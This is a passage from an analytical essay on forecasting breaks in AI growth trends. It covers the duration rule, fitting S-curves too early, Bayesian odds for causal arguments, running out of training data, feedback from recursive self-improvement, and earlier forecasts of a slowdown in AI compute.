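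Errors also kept falling as the record got longer, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest in the main comparison. This supports the guideline to use the longest relevant series, a guideline for which Armstrong and colleagues had found no comparative evidence. A forecaster with good evidence of a recent break, like the one in TasteVal's compute multiplier, still has to use the shorter record since the break and accept the wider margin of error.

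The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, though few series were long enough to test this. So there is little reason to damp trends in technology costs over the next few years, unlike trends in the competition series.

But costs are probably easier to forecast than quantities. In exploratory work, Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. The growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and extending nuclear power's production trend in 1980 would have given a far more optimistic forecast than extending it in 2015. AI spending and revenue are more like production than like unit costs, so forecasts of them will probably have larger errors than the formula gives, even after doubling the variance.

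### The duration rule

Neither damping nor the error formula gives the probability that a trend will end by a certain date. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who places the burden of proof on people who predict a ceiling, uses Lindy's law to estimate it. Under this rule, if a forecaster knows nothing else about a process, the best guess is that it will continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

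The rule follows from one assumption, that the forecaster comes across the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose the trend will last D years in all and is now T years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/D, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within the next t years if D is less than T + t, which is the same as saying that the fraction is greater than T/(T + t). The probability of this is

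1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

When t equals T, the probability is one half, so the median remaining life equals the present age. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but this is true only of the median. The formula gives an infinite mean remaining life, because the probability of surviving another t years falls too slowly as t grows.

Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026, and calculates a 2/9, or 22%, chance that it will end within two years. A forecaster who dates it from 2010, near the start of the modern boom in neural networks, has a 16-year-old trend and gets 2/18, or 11%. One who dates it from 2023 has a three-year-old trend and gets 2/5, or 40%. The choice of start date alone changes the estimate almost fourfold.

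A consistent forecaster uses the same start date for the duration rule and the growth rate. METR's doubling times from January 2026 illustrate this.

| Start of trend | Age in 2026 | Doubling time | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 7 years | 196 days | 22% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 131 days | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 89 days | 50% |

Anyone who extends the 89-day doubling time and quotes a 22% chance of a break is taking the growth rate from a young trend and the chance of a break from an old one. TasteVal's compute multiplier is a more extreme case, because its new growth rate was about ten months old in October 2026. The rule gives a 71% chance that this rate will change within two years.

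"Ending" here means any change of shape, including an acceleration. If upward and downward breaks are equally likely, Alexander's 22% chance that a trend ends within two years implies only an 11% chance that it ends with a slowdown in that time.

The rule's weakest assumption is that we observe a trend at a random moment. People usually start to study a trend once it has become impressive, which may be soon after it takes off or shortly before it ends, and the rule cannot account for either. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong (Stuart, not the J. Scott Armstrong of the Golden Rule) and colleagues (2021) advise caution in using the rule to date the bend of an S-curve. They add that the rule is a poor guide to the curve's final height, because most data on an S-curve lie near the bottom or the top and few lie halfway up. The rule is a reasonable starting point for someone who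 knows only a trend's age, but almost any other relevant fact should override it.

### Counting past breaks

The most relevant evidence would be how often comparable trends have broken. Farmer and Lafond's data contain several clear breaks, but they conclude that breaks are "not so large and so common" as to prevent useful forecasting. That is encouraging, but it doesn't give the frequency of breaks, and their choice of data makes breaks look rarer than they were. They dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. This rule could exclude a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse, even though a forecaster in the tenth year would have extended its trend.

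To estimate the probability of a break in a given year, a researcher would have to count lasting changes in growth rate and divide by the number of years in which one could have occurred. Suppose 100 series, each 20 years long, contained 60 breaks in total. The rate would be 60/2,000, or 3% a year, and the chance of at least one break in four years would be 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. For a seven-year-old trend, the duration rule gives 4/11, or 36%, over the same four years. These counts are invented, but the example shows how much real counts could change a forecast.

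Studies of historical discontinuities in technology may not show how often trends break. A study that counts sudden jumps in performance is counting changes of level, not trend breaks. The count also depends on what is treated as one series. Counting by engine type gives several breaks in the history of airspeed, while counting only the speed record gives one.

Choosing comparable series matters at least as much. For AI spending, the telecom boom of the late 1990s is a better comparison than the price of acrylic fibre. Until someone has counted the breaks in a good set of investment booms, a forecaster can start from the duration rule but should give its results for several start dates, not just the most convenient one.

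### Fitting an S-curve too early

People who expect growth to end often fit an S-curve to the data and read off its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues explain that this rarely works unless the data already extend past the bend, because early data allow a very good estimate of the initial growth rate but hardly any estimate of the ceiling.

Real limits need not take effect gradually, as they do on a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows at its full rate until it reaches half its ceiling and only then begins to slow. Two such curves with ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 can be identical up to 500, so even perfect measurements below that point could not distinguish them. Similarly, if a new product spreads first among enthusiasts and later among everyone else, and the two groups behave differently, early sales are no evidence of how many people will eventually buy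 it.

Random errors in the data make the problem worse, and they tend to make the estimated ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point, where the yearly or daily increase peaks, stayed close to the date of the forecast until the real inflection point arrived. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point, so early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues advise treating such an estimate as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think the limit takes hold very early.

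In another test, Sandberg and colleagues took five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The last point was at about 27% of the ceiling. They repeated the exercise 500 times, and the average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. These averages overstate the method's accuracy, because they had assumed from the start that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, and the midpoint of that range is the true value. They also note that any single estimate is far less certain than the average of 500.

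Forecasts of "peak oil" have shown the same bias for decades. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. Many later forecasters, who had plenty of data and were right that oil is finite, announced that the world peak was near, but production kept rising. Forecasts of COVID-19 infections could be tested sooner. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 fitted a logistic model and predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, there had been at least ten times as many.

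### Solar power

The solar projections in the *World Energy Outlook*, the yearly report of the International Energy Agency (IEA), kept flattening too early. The IEA's longer-range work was also cautious, even in its optimistic high-renewables scenario. Farmer and Lafond report that this scenario had solar panels supplying 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, up from 11% in the previous version. A scenario describes one possible path and is not strictly a forecast.

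Farmer and Lafond compared it with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and supplied about 0.22% of the world's energy, while total energy use was growing by 2.6% a year. Solving

0.0022 × 1.425ᵗ = 0.2 × 1.026ᵗ

gives t = 13.7 years, so solar would supply 20% of all energy by 2027. They offered this only to put the official figures in perspective, and warned that the growth of solar had been far from smooth.

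The extrapolation was much too high, since solar power still supplied only a few per cent of the world's energy in the mid-2020s. Damping the trend with φ = 0.95 would have given about 5% for 2027. Nobody could have known in 2013 that 0.95 was a good choice, but the case shows that a forecaster can be right to reject an early plateau and still be badly wrong in assuming that growth will continue at its full rate for 14 years.

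### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), by the Wharton team that Alexander criticises, fits an S-curve to only 15 data points. These are METR's time horizons for leading models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The fitted curve has its inflection point on 6 June 2025. METR tried this type of curve on earlier data, before rejecting it, and got an inflection point far in the future.

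A logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point, so this fit left room for less than one more doubling after June 2025. At the doubling time METR estimated then, 165 days, AI systems would have reached the ceiling by mid-November 2025, before the paper appeared in February 2026. The fit has a recent bend and a ceiling not far above the current level, which Sandberg and colleagues' work suggests we should expect from an S-curve fitted too early, whether or not a plateau is coming.

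Ge and colleagues also gave the newest models most of the influence on their curve by minimizing squared errors in the time horizon rather than in its logarithm. On that scale, a 10% error at 200 minutes counts 2,500 times as much as a 10% error at 4 minutes (roughly GPT-4's time horizon). Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve. But they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR fitted its curve to logarithms, the S-curve has an extra parameter, and neither curve was tested on new data.

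The data points are themselves estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's public data on 228 tasks and finds that a different statistical model predicts success better overall than METR's baseline method. Changing the method could move the points before anyone fits a curve to them.

Ge and colleagues presented the S-curve as a plausible alternative to exponential growth, not as a rigorous forecast, so the next AI model's departure from the curve does not refute their whole argument. They also built a second forecasting model, which treats an AI system's ability as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning skill, each following its own S-curve. They estimated that basic ability had passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026. This second forecast stays close to METR's until about July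 2026 and then flattens, so AI models from early 2026 could not provide evidence against it.

This second model at least includes a reason for the plateau, but it is based on little evidence. The inflection point for reasoning was still in the future when Ge and colleagues estimated it, and they had only 14 months of reasoning models to work from. METR's update of November 2026 is evidence against a plateau starting in July, at least on tasks with checkable results.

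Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of several S-curves, each starting later than the last, grows roughly exponentially and then flattens. In their simplified version, growth slows each time one component matures. Growth has sped up since 2023, according to METR's doubling times. The arrival of reasoning could explain this, but if so, another new technique could speed growth up again. Ge and colleagues accept that the data alone cannot rule out either exponential growth or a plateau. They think the forecast depends on whether another advance as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology.

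## What a causal argument for a break must show

People who predict a trend break usually defend it with a causal argument, which explains what would change the growth rate, by how much, when, and why those affected could not work around it. Forecasters disagree about how good this argument has to be, and about whether someone who expects the trend to continue must give one too.

### Who has to make the case

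Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, the full report behind the projections for Google DeepMind, treats extrapolation as the default. A forecaster looks at how a series has grown, investigates the causes, and assumes growth will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this." Epoch's researchers examined compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and found no single compelling argument that progress would stop before 2030.

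A forecaster who looks for a single compelling argument can miss a risk spread over several inputs. Suppose each of five inputs has an independent 10% chance of running short by 2030. No single input gives an obvious reason to expect a break, but the chance that at least one runs short is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some alarming level. If they have a model of AI progress, he asks whether it includes the growth of data centres and algorithms, and where earlier models, such as the AI Futures Model, went wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, he asks why the duration rule doesn't apply.

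But the duration rule favours continuation only over short periods. For a trend that is seven years old, it gives a 59% chance of a change within ten years. So someone who extends the AI trend from 2026 to 2036 is contradicting Alexander's own default and needs an argument as much as the sceptic does.

Other critics reject the default altogether and say that extrapolation is not evidence unless it comes with an account of what causes the growth. A puppy that kept doubling its weight every two months would outweigh an elephant by its second birthday, but we don't expect this because we know that dogs stop growing. Investors want to know what a company will sell and to whom before they assume that a share price that tripled over the last three years will triple again over the next three.

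These critics are right that a trend does not cause its own continuation. But Farmer and Lafond's extrapolations of technology costs used no causal account and still showed no significant bias for about a decade, so past growth is evidence about series of that kind. A forecaster still needs some causal knowledge to decide whether AI spending behaves more like a technology's cost or a share price.

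Which forecast has the burden of proof can also depend on the trend the forecaster picks. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for about two centuries, so someone who expects AI to multiply that rate seems to be predicting a break. But over the last ten thousand years growth has mostly sped up, which makes recent steady growth look like the exception. If the series starts in the mid-1960s, when output grew by 5 or 6% a year, the trend is a slowdown to about 3%.

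Some forecasters assign the burden of proof to neither side and ask only for probabilities. This seems the best approach, because a burden of proof is a rough way of stating a starting probability. When Epoch's researchers ask for an "obvious reason", they are giving continuation of the trend a high probability without saying how high. Once both sides state their probabilities, they can calculate how much evidence each needs.

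### How strong the evidence must be

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a break are the probability of a break divided by the probability of no break. When new evidence arrives, the forecaster multiplies:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if a break is coming) / P(evidence if no break is coming)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Alexander's 22% chance of a change within two years is 2/9 before rounding, so the odds are 2/7. Raising the probability to 50%, or odds of 1, requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5, and raising it to 80%, or odds of 4, requires a ratio of 14.

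| Starting probability | Starting odds | Likelihood ratio to reach 50% | Likelihood ratio to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1/8 | 8 | 32 |
| 22% | 2/7 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 40% | 2/3 | 1.5 | 6 |

Someone who specifically predicts a slowdown starts from the 11% in the first row and needs evidence more than twice as strong. The duration rule gives the 40% in the last row for a trend that began in 2023.

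An argument can sound convincing and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. Suppose people offer a plausible reason for a slowdown in 90% of the periods before a real break and in 80% of all other periods. The ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and hearing such a reason raises the probability of a break from 22% to only 24%. An argument is strong evidence only if people can rarely make one like it when no break is coming.

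Two independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9, which raises a probability of 22% to 72%. If the second argument restates the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability rises only to 46%. Forecasters who read ten articles about the same limit and count them as ten independent pieces of evidence will become far too confident.

Bayes' rule also gives a way to question a change of mind. Someone who in 2021 gave a 20% chance that AI would match human experts by 2036, and who now gives 50%, has raised the odds from 1/4 to 1. This person must have seen evidence four times as likely if AI will match experts by 2036 as if it won't, and should be able to say what it was.

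### Five questions for any argument

A forecaster can roughly estimate the likelihood ratio of an argument about chips or data by asking five questions.

1. What is the mechanism? It has to act on the series in the forecast and not just on something related to it.
2. How large is the effect? A limit that lowers the growth factor from 3 to 2.9 is real but hardly matters.
3. By what date will it take effect? A limit that is twenty years away is no reason to expect a break within two.
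4. How will the people affected respond? If a shortage would cost companies billions, they will spend billions to avoid it.
5. Why did the trend survive earlier versions of the same limit? If people have announced the limit before, something must be different this time.

The last question is the easiest to forget, and it helps most with limits that sound obvious, such as the finite supply of oil.

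### The limit on shrinking transistors

By 1995, Moore's law had held for three decades, and most people would have put the burden of proof on anyone who expected it to end. But engineers had a strong argument that one part of it, the shrinking of transistors, could not continue for long. The smallest features on a new chip were about 350 nanometres (billionths of a metre) wide, and neighbouring atoms in a silicon crystal are about a quarter of a nanometre apart. A transistor only a few atoms long can't switch off properly, because electrons leak through it.

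The argument also gives a date for the break. If the number of transistors on a given area doubles every two years, their width halves every four. Starting at 350 nanometres in 1995, the width reaches 5 nanometres after 6.1 halvings, around 2020, and 1 nanometre after 8.5, around 2029. A forecaster who knew only that the limit lay between 1 and 5 nanometres would still have known the date to within about nine years.

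Earlier limits on shrinking had turned out to be avoidable. People had expected the standard way of making chips, which uses light to print patterns on silicon, to fail once the patterns became finer than the wavelength of the light. Engineers avoided that limit by changing the method, using shorter wavelengths and better optics. No change of method can avoid the limit set by the size of atoms.

Transistors did start to shrink more slowly, but sooner than the calculation implies. "3-nanometre" is a marketing label, and chips sold under it have transistor gates more than ten nanometres long. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, when manufacturers could no longer lower the voltage enough to keep faster chips from overheating. The size of atoms therefore gave a latest possible date for the break, and other physical limits took effect first.

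Chipmakers responded with new materials, taller transistors and chips designed for particular tasks, so computing power per chip kept rising. AI developers also bought more chips. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, while doubling every two years is only 1.4-fold growth a year. If chips had stopped improving but developers had kept increasing their purchases at the same rate, 4.5-fold annual growth would have fallen to about 3.2-fold. The argument from the size of atoms is therefore a strong basis for forecasting transistor width but a much weaker one for forecasting AI training compute.

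### Running out of human text

Language models learn from text, which developers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text, after adjusting for quality and repeated use of the same text. If trends continued, language models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained them on far more text than is efficient for their size.

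This argument has a clear mechanism, and its predicted date does not depend heavily on the size of the stock. Datasets for general-purpose AI recently grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, doubling the estimated stock delays exhaustion by about eight months, and a tenfold increase delays it by 2.3 years.

The argument is much weaker on the size of the effect. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out of human-written text* (2024) reports that Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind the estimate, said the field might struggle to maintain its pace once it had used up the supply of human writing. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a "data wall", at which performance stops improving however long the training lasts. A mild slowdown and a complete stop imply very different forecasts, and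 the estimate of 300 trillion tokens is compatible with both.

Repetition has made the argument seem better supported than it is. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* repeats a warning about "peak data" from the AI Index, a yearly review of the field, and suggests that AI may be approaching a structural ceiling. The warning is that text will run out between 2026 and 2032, the same range that Villalobos and colleagues gave. It probably rests on their estimate, so a forecaster should not count the two as separate evidence.

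If human-written text runs short, developers can also train on images, audio and video, or have AI systems generate synthetic data. For example, they can use computing power to produce training data by letting a reasoning model attempt a problem many times and rewarding the attempts that reach a correct answer. Epoch AI accepts that human-written text might run out by 2030 but judges the problem "surmountable" for these reasons.

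The 2024 estimate already revised the limit once, updating an analysis that Epoch AI published in 2022. Epoch's Capabilities Index showed no clear slowdown up to September 2026, so anyone who expected progress to slow at the start of 2026 has been wrong so far, but the predicted period runs until 2032.

There are signs in 2026 that good text is scarce. In July, TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are rushing to buy old books in bulk") described single orders of 1,000 to a million books. Booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months. Companies may be buying books because they have used up the good text online, but also because scanning a book they own carries less legal risk than downloading a pirated copy.

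A forecaster could treat these purchases as evidence in the odds calculation. Suppose such a rush had an 80% chance of happening if a data shortage were about to cause a slowdown, and a 50% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio would be 1.6, enough to raise the probability of a slowdown within two years from 11% to 17%. The 80% and 50% are guesses, but other reasonable values probably wouldn't make the purchases strong evidence.

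Developers who depend on a language with less text should run out of training data sooner. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of the content on the web. If the share of usable text is similar, a company that trained only on Chinese would run out more than four years before one that used every language. The Chinese government now treats data as strategic infrastructure and has a plan, running to 2028, to build national datasets for AI. Nobody yet knows whether these will be large or good enough, but simple forecasts of exhaustion leave out this kind of response.

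New web pages will add less to the stock than their number suggests. Kumari's *What happens when AI learns from info increasingly shaped by AI itself?* describes a Pew Research Center analysis of nearly 490,000 pages. In its sample from July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of those published after ChatGPT's release. AI-written pages often rephrase existing ones, so they can repeat a claim many times without adding information.

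Research on synthetic data has had encouraging but limited results. The study that describes the data wall also reports sustained improvement, when human text is limited, from training AI systems to generate new text from human sources. Buș (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își schimbă regulile de învățare*, covers an experiment at Tel Aviv University and Stanford in which one model invented sequences of symbols, and kept adjusting them to make better exercises, while another learned to predict them. The second model became better at predicting language, images, music, computer code and DNA, and improved further with more computing power. However, it could not learn facts about the world this way, so synthetic data may replace human text for teaching skills but not knowledge.

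The case for a data limit would be stronger if much of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms actually came from better data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, count this possibility among the best reasons to doubt that AI progress will speed up. They think filtering web text more carefully gives a one-time gain, while companies could probably keep expanding the data for later stages of training, perhaps with the help of AI. Hardly any figures on AI companies' data spending are public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the one-time gain remains.

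The argument is a good basis for forecasting that developers will use up public human text. But it includes no estimate of how much this would slow AI progress or AI spending, and no convincing reason why substitutes for that text would fail, so its likelihood ratio for a break in those series is probably not far above 1.

### Predicting an acceleration

People who predict an upward break have to meet the same standard. Their main argument in AI is that automated research creates a feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research and that research produces still better AI. *AI in 2030* lists this among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that "the existence of a feedback structure supplies no growth law by itself." For decades, engineers have used computers to design better computers, yet the semiconductor industry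 has needed more and more research effort to keep its progress steady.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, tried to supply the missing number. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, researchers improve algorithmic efficiency, so that training a model of a given ability takes less computation. More efficient algorithms give more capable models, which then add to the research effort. The acceleration sustains itself if

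(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

The estimated return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured in points on Epoch's index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). For the product of the return to research and the effect of capability on research effort to exceed 1, each extra point must raise research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

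The actual gain seems to be smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's technical staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

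Feedback below the threshold can still cause a trend break. Suppose the product of the three terms is L, and human researchers and computing power keep growing at their usual rates. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain L times as large, then another L² times as large, and so on. When L is below 1, the total, including the original gain, is 1/(1 − L) times the original, and the long-run growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is higher by the same factor. The table applies this formula to the fourfold gain and to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

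| Rise in productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | L | Growth rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |

The figures in all three rows are probably too high, because they rely on people's impressions of their own productivity and because research also depends on experiments, which faster staff cannot fully replace. A forecaster can reject a runaway acceleration and still expect growth to settle at a higher rate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before would fit feedback of this kind, although other causes could also explain it.

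Small changes to the inputs can reverse the conclusion about self-sustaining acceleration. The 9% is an average, and the gain per point has probably risen over time. If the whole fourfold increase came within the last nine points, the recent gain would already be at the threshold. The calculation also uses a 2024 estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but a newer estimate is tenfold. Changing only that input raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the measured 9%.

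But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower the return again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. By another estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, which would raise the threshold to 18%. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough, and given these alternatives, it can't support a confident forecast in either direction.

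An acceleration could also run into a bottleneck and end as a one-time jump in level. Suppose training a model involves two steps that take equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computing for that step to zero, the total falls by only half. Growth is much faster while the total is falling and then returns to its old rate. Progress may also be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer, in which case AI would get much better at research benchmarks without getting much better at other work.

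*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. METR tested how much such agents can do on NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that people had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, and that a further 1% speedup took them about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. METR gave each of six AI models up to $10,000, which would pay for a gain of about 4% from human researchers, and the models made only small contributions. The models started from a highly optimised version with few easy improvements left, so the test is weak evidence of how they would do on a new problem.

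In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the nine economists argue that a rapid acceleration should be taken seriously. They list possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats bottlenecks as certain, but it shows only that an acceleration is possible, as are most breaks that never happen.

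Evidence from inside AI companies gives more direct support. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Sceptics expect AI to lack good judgement about what to try next, so this comparison is more relevant than a count of lines of code.

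Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that automation will expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. One estimate puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's contribution to research matches this share, and labour can partly replace computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour would multiply research effort by only 100^(1/3), or about 4.6. The increase would be smaller if every new idea needed its own expensive experiment. Studies of how far labour can replace computing power in AI research have been inconclusive.

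Forecasts from August 2025 offer starting probabilities for a large acceleration. In a METR study, the median AI expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 8%. To reach 50%, the median expert would need evidence that is 4 times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it is not (a likelihood ratio of 4), and the median superforecaster would need a ratio of 11.5.

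The faster growth that TasteVal and METR have measured since late 2025 is what we would expect early in such an acceleration. But a short spurt would look much the same after a year, so a likelihood ratio of two or three seems easier to defend than one of ten. A ratio of 2.5 would raise the experts' probability from 20% to 38% and the superforecasters' from 8% to 18%.

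## Earlier forecasts that AI compute growth would slow

Some forecasts of a slowdown in AI computing are now old enough to check. A 2022 forecast that growth in the computing power used to train AI models would slow was largely right, though growth stayed very fast. A 2025 forecast of a slowdown in companies' spending on data centres was badly wrong. Telecoms investment around 2000 is a useful comparison because the people who expected it to keep growing were wrong.

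### The 3.4-month doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 11.5-fold a year and 300,000-fold in all. OpenAI's researchers expected cost and physics to limit the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident it would stop soon. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

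Less than four years later, Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, argued that this growth could not last and that a slowdown "may have already begun." They were writing for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their reasons were that training was expensive, the supply of AI chips was limited, and splitting one model across thousands of processors caused communication bottlenecks between them.

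The cost calculation used the petaFLOPS-day, which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on Google's chips. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had needed about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days in 2020, so training it would have cost around $1.65 million. If compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a model would need over a million petaFLOPS-days by the end of 2021, at a cost of more than $450 million. One training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the US economy produces in a year by June 2026. Halving the price of computing every two years would delay that last date only to May 2027.

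Lohn and Musser reached a similar date from the chip supply. They projected that by the end of 2025, a single model that kept to the trend would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If they had underestimated the number of chips tenfold, the limit would have come only a year later. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest. Like the argument from the size of atoms, theirs did not depend on precise estimates, and neither cheaper chips nor more factories could have delayed the break for long.

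These forecasts were right that training compute would not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3 (May 2020) at 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 (March 2023) at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table starts from GPT-3 and applies growth factors that a forecaster could have measured by mid-2020.

| Basis of the forecast | Growth factor per year | Forecast for March 2023 (FLOP) | Forecast ÷ GPT-4 |
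|---|---|---|---|
| No further growth | 1 | 3 × 10²³ | 0.015 |
| All notable models since 2010 | 3.2 | 8 × 10²⁴ | 0.4 |
| Models among the ten largest when released | 6.9 | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 |
| OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time | 11.5 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 15 |

OpenAI's forecast was too high partly because of the models it included. Its researchers picked well-known results that "used a lot of compute for their time", and their graph ended around AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used most of its computing power for simulated games. Epoch AI treats AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers, because these two systems alone make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

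Without them, Epoch still finds that compute growth among the largest models slowed to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018 (80% interval: October 2016 to August 2019). The slowdown therefore probably began before Lohn and Musser started writing. They had noticed that GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing power the trend implied, though elsewhere they described the trend as more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3.

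Growth of four- to fivefold a year is still extremely fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows 625-fold in four years, compared with about 18,000-fold if it doubled every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser correctly ruled out the faster rate but did not estimate what rate would follow it. They wrote that growth would probably "slow rather than end abruptly", and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing power, so few readers would have concluded that they should prepare for a 625-fold increase.

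Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend as much on a single model as was spent on the search for the Higgs boson. If the computing power used in training had grown 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3, with no fall in prices, training would have reached that cost only in mid-2026. Their cost argument was very strong evidence against growth of 11.5-fold a year but almost no evidence against growth of 4.5-fold.

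Their own calculations included a large increase in compute. They estimated that a "GPT-4" with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. That is around 120 times as much compute as GPT-3 used and about twice Epoch's estimate for the real GPT-4. The match is partly luck, since they gave no date and OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. Still, this projection would have prepared a policymaker better than the forecast of a slowdown alone.

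CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, which covers later work by the centre, reports that the computing power of the largest models was growing more slowly in the early 2020s. This agrees with Epoch's finding. The summary also suggests that demand for the largest models was slowing, but weak demand is hard to reconcile with computing power that grew at least fourfold a year.

### Wall Street's forecasts for 2026

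In September 2025, Investor's Business Daily reported that Wall Street expected the boom in cloud spending to fade the following year. GCN's *Cloud capex slowdown projected for 2026* (2025) retells that article. Morgan Stanley forecast that growth in cloud capex would fall from 56% in 2025 to 16% in 2026. Evercore ISI expected a fall from 64% to 18%, and Goldman Sachs, in GCN's version, from 64% to 26%. Analysts expected capex growth at six large companies, including Apple, to fall from 54% to 19%. GCN's version contains errors, such as labeling a 2026 forecast as 2024, so small differences between these figures mean little.

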